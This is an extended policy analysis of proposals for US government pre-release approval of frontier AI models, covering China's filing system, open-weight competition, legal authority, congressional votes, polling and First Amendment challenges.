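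Approval would be much harder on a company just big enough to challenge the leaders. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has trained its first model above the threshold would need about $100 million more from investors to get through a 60-day review with nothing to sell. OpenAI would keep selling its previous model. Bannon's accusation is therefore fairly weak as a defence of small developers, but it has some force for the fourth or fifth competitor at the frontier. Congress could help such companies by giving their first models priority in review over those of established firms.

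Approval might also reduce the risk of a real cartel. Without a law, laboratories that want to slow down together have to agree among themselves, and antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. Ohio Republican Bob Latta proposed an exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* for companies that coordinate delays solely to reduce AI security risks. Such a private agreement could let the largest laboratories set the pace for everyone. Smaller companies could at least read the terms of a public rule and object.

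### How China approves AI services

China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer many AI services to the public, although opponents of approval often describe a race in which only American companies would have to wait for government review.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover every company that uses them to choose what users in China see, but only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a provider now usually files its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its generative service with the provincial office. Applications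 that only call on a model already filed by someone else need a lighter local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

The assessment mostly tests the content of the model's answers. A technical document from February 2024, which the authorities later turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and stolen trade secrets. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The company must also check samples of its training data. There is no comparable pass mark for how much the model could help someone build a weapon or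 break into a network.

How long this takes is harder to establish. Regulators have 30 working days to complete an algorithm filing once the papers are in order, but lawyers commonly tell clients to allow several months for the generative AI filing. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August. It spent part of that time waiting for the new rules to take effect.

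Completed filings rose from 64 by December 2023 to 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in *China Daily*. Another 446 services completed the process in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2025 filings averaged more than eight a week. The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 72 more for March and April.

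Few of these are frontier models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* reported that Beijing had registered 201 models. Companies had made 109 of them by adapting models already on the register, and 80 served particular industries such as education or manufacturing. The totals also leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

Chinese developers have still released new models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 between 11 February and 16 June 2026, 55 and 70 days apart. An approval requirement therefore doesn't have to halt an industry. But the Chinese example is poor evidence that the NSA could work as fast, since asking a model 1,000 questions is much easier than finding out whether it can take over a company's network. Publishing a model's weights also may not count as offering a public service in China, in which case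 Z.ai could release them without waiting for a filing.

Holding American models for review would reduce America's lead over China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If American companies released everything 60 days later and Chinese companies carried on as before, the average lead in publicly available models would shrink to about five months, and the narrowest to about two. However, American officials and the developer would have the new model throughout the review, so the country could still use it for defence if the law allowed. Chinese developers who train their models partly on the answers of American ones would also have to wait for those answers.

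### Models from abroad that anyone can download

If the government refused to approve a model, how long the public went without its new abilities would depend on how quickly open-weight models caught up. Epoch AI found that in the first part of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The two figures don't match closely, because at 14 points a year the frontier would take nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

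The true gap may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and argued that the gap is almost twice as wide as the public ones suggest. It acknowledged that its data were imperfect and that open models may have scored too low on the private tests because some testers ran them through outside hosting companies. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

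If officials refused to approve an American model in January because it was too good at hacking, the public could therefore expect to be able to download a free model with similar hacking ability by about July. The refusal could still help. AISI regards the interval as time for defenders with the best closed models to act before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards. But the benefit depends on officials giving the refused model to the people who maintain the software that hospitals and power companies use.

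American officials can test a foreign model once it is public, but no American agency could have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2. When CAISI tested the model, it found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and significantly below that of the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attack code, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

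Congress could restrict who uses these models. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October with New York Republican Nick LaLota, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. That would protect federal offices from a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model at home. Congress could also forbid American websites and cloud companies to host unapproved models. This would inconvenience ordinary businesses far more than a determined attacker, who could get a copy from a site abroad.

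The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* noted that the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-source models yet. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes open models do more good than harm, because a system that helps stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, called that overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In late October, Epoch's researchers found evidence supporting Papadatos. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

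## Whether approval could be enacted and survive in court

Bannon wants the president to impose approval by executive order, whereas Gottheimer, Jayapal and Sanders want Congress to pass a law. Either way, a company that had to hold back a finished model would probably sue, arguing that the government was censoring speech.

### What a president could order alone

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. More recently, the Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. An executive order requiring AI companies to seek approval would therefore need an existing statute behind it. Trump appears to think he already has enough power. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY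 power over these companies!" he posted in September while arguing against new rules, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Officials have already used export controls to stop a model. The law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States, but not stop an American company from serving Americans. The June order against Anthropic worked as a recall only because the company could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A developer able to check its customers' nationality could obey such an order and keep serving Americans.

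Export controls would also give a president the least power over open-weight models, because the rules generally exempt published software. These models cannot be recalled once they are released. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, called the June letter the first direct use of export controls on model weights. Biden's officials had issued a rule in January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. That rule also exempted published weights.

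The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader. It lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, but a dangerous model built in San Francisco is mostly a domestic threat. The act also forbids restrictions on trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempts to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets a president "regulate" imports. The justices might be as reluctant to read it as authorising a licensing system for software.

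The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used to make developers report their test results, gives much weaker support for requiring approval. It lets a president put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A lawyer might stretch that power by arguing that a computing centre is a facility that the president can deny to a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the act to get goods made, and a court would probably find it a strange basis for keeping a product off the market. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

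A president has the most freedom over what the government itself buys, so an order that withheld contracts, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested, would be the easiest to defend. But several courts blocked Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' employees because they doubted that a law about efficient purchasing authorized it.

Any executive order would last only as long as a president wanted it, as Biden's did. Voters also show little support for giving presidents this role. Only 11 per cent of the 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 for Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* said the president should regulate AI, compared with 28 per cent who chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

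### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, by 1 December Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44, counting the independents who sit with the Democrats. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump will be able to veto its bills for two years.

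The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill. A filibuster is a refusal to end debate, and overcoming one takes 60 senators.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

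If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would need 28 Republicans there to override a veto.

Finding four Republican senators to break a filibuster looks possible, since Hawley has already sponsored a testing bill and others have criticised the industry. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with a simple majority. Overriding a veto would be harder, because it would take 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those in the chamber. Hawley's own ambitions are modest. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

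Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields websites from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. National Law Review suggested that AI provisions might have to go into a defence or spending bill that Congress must pass. But party leaders tend to remove anything that endangers such a bill, as they did in 2025 with a provision to preempt state AI laws.

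The assumption that every Democrat would vote yes is also doubtful, because Democrats disagree about licensing and about which agency should be in charge. Roll Call reported that Trahan told the September assembly in Washington her bill would keep responsibility in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Gottheimer would give the job to the NSA. If five Democratic senators voted against an NSA bill, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto.

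Some newly elected Democrats want strong controls on AI. Crowell & Moring noted that Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat. They will make Democrats in Congress more eager to pass an approval law, but passing one still requires more Republican votes.

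Trump could also change his mind. National Law Review wrote that a bad election might lead the administration to reconsider its resistance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March. The framework asks Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. A bill that fit the framework would have a better chance of becoming law but would probably leave out government approval of models.

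### Stalled talks and rival committees

The Senate's most promising bipartisan talks were already in trouble before the election. On 15 September John Thune, then majority leader, said he was still working with Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether their bill would get "any traction", Roll Call reported. A day later, Republican senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than officials. Any senator can block such a request by objecting. Kennedy said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

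By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. Cantwell was not a negotiator but had given the negotiators feedback. If she takes over Cruz's committee in January, she will decide which bill it considers, and she has said she opposes a light-touch approach. Her chairmanship would make a strong bill more likely to reach the Senate floor, but may make it harder to win Republican votes there.

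Democrats have not settled which committees should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues reported. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who kept the post and has not said what he wants.

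Approval legislation falls under the jurisdiction of several committees. House leaders sent the Gottheimer-Lawler bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, MeriTalk reported. Each could demand changes, and a fight over who regulates the NSA's new role could use up much of the two years. A select committee would concentrate expertise, but unless the House gave it power to write legislation, the older committees would still have to act.

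In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, and it began with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and assess AI system malfunctions. A caucus can't send a bill to the floor, but it could help Moran find some of the 31 Republicans needed to override a veto.

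Committees can investigate without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. The committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Investigations won't stop a release, but they could produce some of the evidence that an approval law would need.

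### The argument over state laws

Republicans and AI companies have usually wanted an end to separate state rules in return for federal safety rules. The June House draft offered such a trade. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, while leaving them free to regulate models after deployment and to pass general laws, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Houchin, one of its sponsors, said fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete.

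DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that the harm from its sweeping preemption would outweigh the good its rules would do.

The new majorities have strengthened the opponents of preemption. Most Democratic proposals would set a federal minimum and let states go further. That would please the governors and attorneys general who fought the 2025 moratorium, but it would remove much of a federal law's appeal to industry. A sponsor may need preemption to win 11 Republican senators, but including it may lose Democrats. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers had still not agreed on preemption by 4 December.

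As a compromise, Congress could create a federal approval body and preempt only state laws that require separate approval of the same models. States would keep their laws on chatbots, hiring and fraud, and companies would not need separate approval from fifty states. States would have to rely on the federal government to address the danger that most worries Bannon and Sanders, and they might reasonably want their approval power back if the federal body missed its deadlines.

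### How a Republican's bill failed in Utah

The White House has also opposed rules much weaker than approval, including Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, which did not require any state testing or approval. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents to a state office within 15 days and, if minors were likely to use their large chatbots, publish a child protection plan.

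In a letter of 12 February, the White House called Utah's bill to require published safety plans "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reported, and the state Senate let it die. A letter from a popular Republican president's staff can stop a bill in a Republican legislature, even though the White House cannot veto state bills. An administration that opposed that requirement is unlikely to sign a law that lets officials refuse to approve a model.

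Fiefia's easy primary win that June suggests a Republican can defy the White House on AI and survive a primary. It doesn't show that Utah Republicans want the federal government to approve AI models, because other issues may have decided the race and HB 286 was far from an approval law.

If Fiefia reintroduces HB 286 in 2027, federal law might override it. The July version of the Frontier Act would override most of the bill, but Trahan's revision would let a more protective Utah law stand.

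### Campaign money

A Republican in Congress who considered following Fiefia would also have to think about campaign money. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports a single national rule. Meta set up its own committees.

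People who want stricter rules also raised money. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First to support candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. The donation is awkward for the alliance because its conservative wing tells politicians to refuse AI companies' money, and it gives Bannon another reason to suspect that regulation would protect established AI companies from competitors. According to the Associated Press, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, which goes much further than requiring approval.

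Money can affect a vote in Congress without changing who wins an election. The prospect of a few million dollars of hostile adverts in the next primary could deter a House Republican who might otherwise be one of the 31 needed to pass approval. The November results may have weakened that threat. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reported that voters had rejected candidates backed by the industry. But Democrats did well across the country, so many of those candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their adverts.

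### What the polls asked

Campaigners on both sides of the alliance say the public agrees with them, but whether it does depends on the question asked. The table shows five questions from four surveys: an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and a University of Maryland study, whose dates and sample come from RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025).

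| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast", 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government safety review of the most advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk? | 80% yes |
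| Verasight | Same | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |
| University of Maryland | 1,202 adults, 30 July–7 August 2025 | Should decision-making AI programs have to pass a government test before use? | 79% yes |

The AP-NORC result measures concern about AI rather than support for a particular policy. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a tax, a union contract or a ban. The AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory testing without specifying what would happen to a model that did badly, so its result does not measure support for government approval.

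Verasight's figure of 80 per cent does not establish support for approval, because the question supposed that somebody had already found a risk, and officials with only an emergency stop power could act then too. An approval law would also hold back a model whose test results were inconclusive, and none of these surveys asked about that. The drop to 49 per cent when Verasight asked who should have the final say suggests that support for approval is softer than support for testing. The Maryland question comes closest to asking about approval, because the program would have to pass its test. But it concerned software that makes decisions, and the test would look for bias, security flaws and regulatory violations, not help with a bioweapon.

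Wording changed the results even within one survey. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It was lowest for national security testing when the question included the objections, and highest for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. Respondents also preferred safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66 per cent to 21. Hawley's testing programme is therefore closer to the typical voter's view than Sanders's supporters are.

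Republican support for compulsory testing seems real. In the same survey, 62 per cent of Republicans chose required review. The sample included about 339 Republicans, so its stated margin of 4.2 points grows to roughly:

4.2 × √(1007/339) ≈ 7 points

Even the low end of that range, 55 per cent, is a majority. But the pollsters recruited from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error does not account for any bias this causes. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports more support in a May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71 per cent of Republican voters favoured mandatory testing and 17 per cent favoured voluntary testing. However, the group campaigns for testing, and its question was about independent testers, who need not work for the government.

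### How many votes turned on AI

In an NBC exit poll in November, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin reported. Other accounts of the poll describe the subject as "AI and data centers". This combined 56 per cent could also have named several other issues. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit poll that the election was mainly a judgment on Trump and the economy.

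People also oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed having one in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and its makers.

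The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation may partly reflect voters who turned against data centres because Democrats were campaigning against them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that majorities of Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but most of them still voted Republican. A Republican senator who promised to restrict data centres but voted against approval might therefore lose very few supporters.

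### Is releasing a model speech?

If Congress passed an approval law, opponents would challenge it in court as a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it is published. American judges distrust such bans more than punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. But in 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

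The argument works only if releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedents involve encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, to get a licence before he published an encryption program. Two of three appeals judges ruled in 1999 that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but it never did because the government loosened its rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001, a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

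Developers can build a fairly good case on these decisions. Publishing weights gives information to anyone who wants to study them. Companies also train models to produce some answers rather than others, which resembles an editor's work, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. Users have their own interest in receiving a model's output.

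The government would reply that people write source code for other people to read, whereas nobody can read an argument in billions of weights. The judges in Bernstein's case limited their ruling to source code. Developers also don't choose the particular sentences a model produces. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. And if a model breaks into a hospital's network, that act is much closer to burglary than to publishing.

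Courts might rule differently on different parts of a review. If the NSA held back a model because it could run a cyberattack, the law would target what software does, and the DVD case would help the government. If the NSA held it back because it explained how to make a nerve agent, the government would be objecting to the content of the words, and judges would examine its reasons more closely. The government might still win, since in 2010 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid giving terrorist groups even advice on peaceful methods. Judges would probably look hardest at a ban on publishing weights, because publishing weights resembles Bernstein's case more than selling access does.

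Judges tend to give Congress more room on national security than they give a president acting alone. Judges blocked Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an act of Congress that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. An approval statute would therefore have a much better chance in court than the executive order Bannon wants.

### The American AI Security Act and the film censors' rules

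Even if releasing a model is speech, the government can sometimes require permission first. The Supreme Court set out how in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have allowed it. The Court overturned his conviction because Maryland's system lacked three safeguards:

- The censor must, within a short and fixed time, either grant permission or go to court.
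- The censor must prove in court that the law does not protect the speech.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill does best on time limits, because the developer may go ahead once the NSA's deadline passes. Even so, its 60-day maximum may be too long. In 1968 the Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. Three years later, in a case about pictures seized by customs officers, it allowed officials 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 more to decide. Testing a model takes far longer than watching a film, so judges might accept the NSA's timetable. They would be less likely to accept a recommendation that the developer could not carry out, since it might keep the model off the market indefinitely.

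The bill does worse on the burden of proof, because the NSA would not have to convince a judge before its recommendations took effect. The developer would have to sue, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence. The government could answer that later cases relaxed the rule. In 1990 three justices said that a city licensing sex shops need not start the lawsuit, partly because a business has good reason to sue. A frontier developer also has good reason to sue, and it has the lawyers to do so. In 2002 the Court also held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to permits unrelated to content, such as those for large gatherings in a park. That would help the government only if judges saw the NSA's review as a check on what models do rather than on the content of their output.

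Congress could easily add a fast hearing. Ordinary lawsuits against agencies can take months, and a frontier model may lose its lead in seven weeks.

A law that required only testing, such as S. 2938, would be easier to defend in court because release would not depend on the content of the model's output. A developer might instead argue that its model weights are trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984, and demand compensation if the Energy Department disclosed them.

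Congress could make approval much easier to defend by requiring the government to go to a judge before the 60 days ran out and prove, in a closed hearing if necessary, that the model should stay unreleased. It could copy the judge's role from Anthropic's October draft but set a lower threshold. This would still be an important loss for supporters of strict approval, because an inconclusive test would no longer keep a model off the market. The law would work much like compulsory testing with an emergency stop power.
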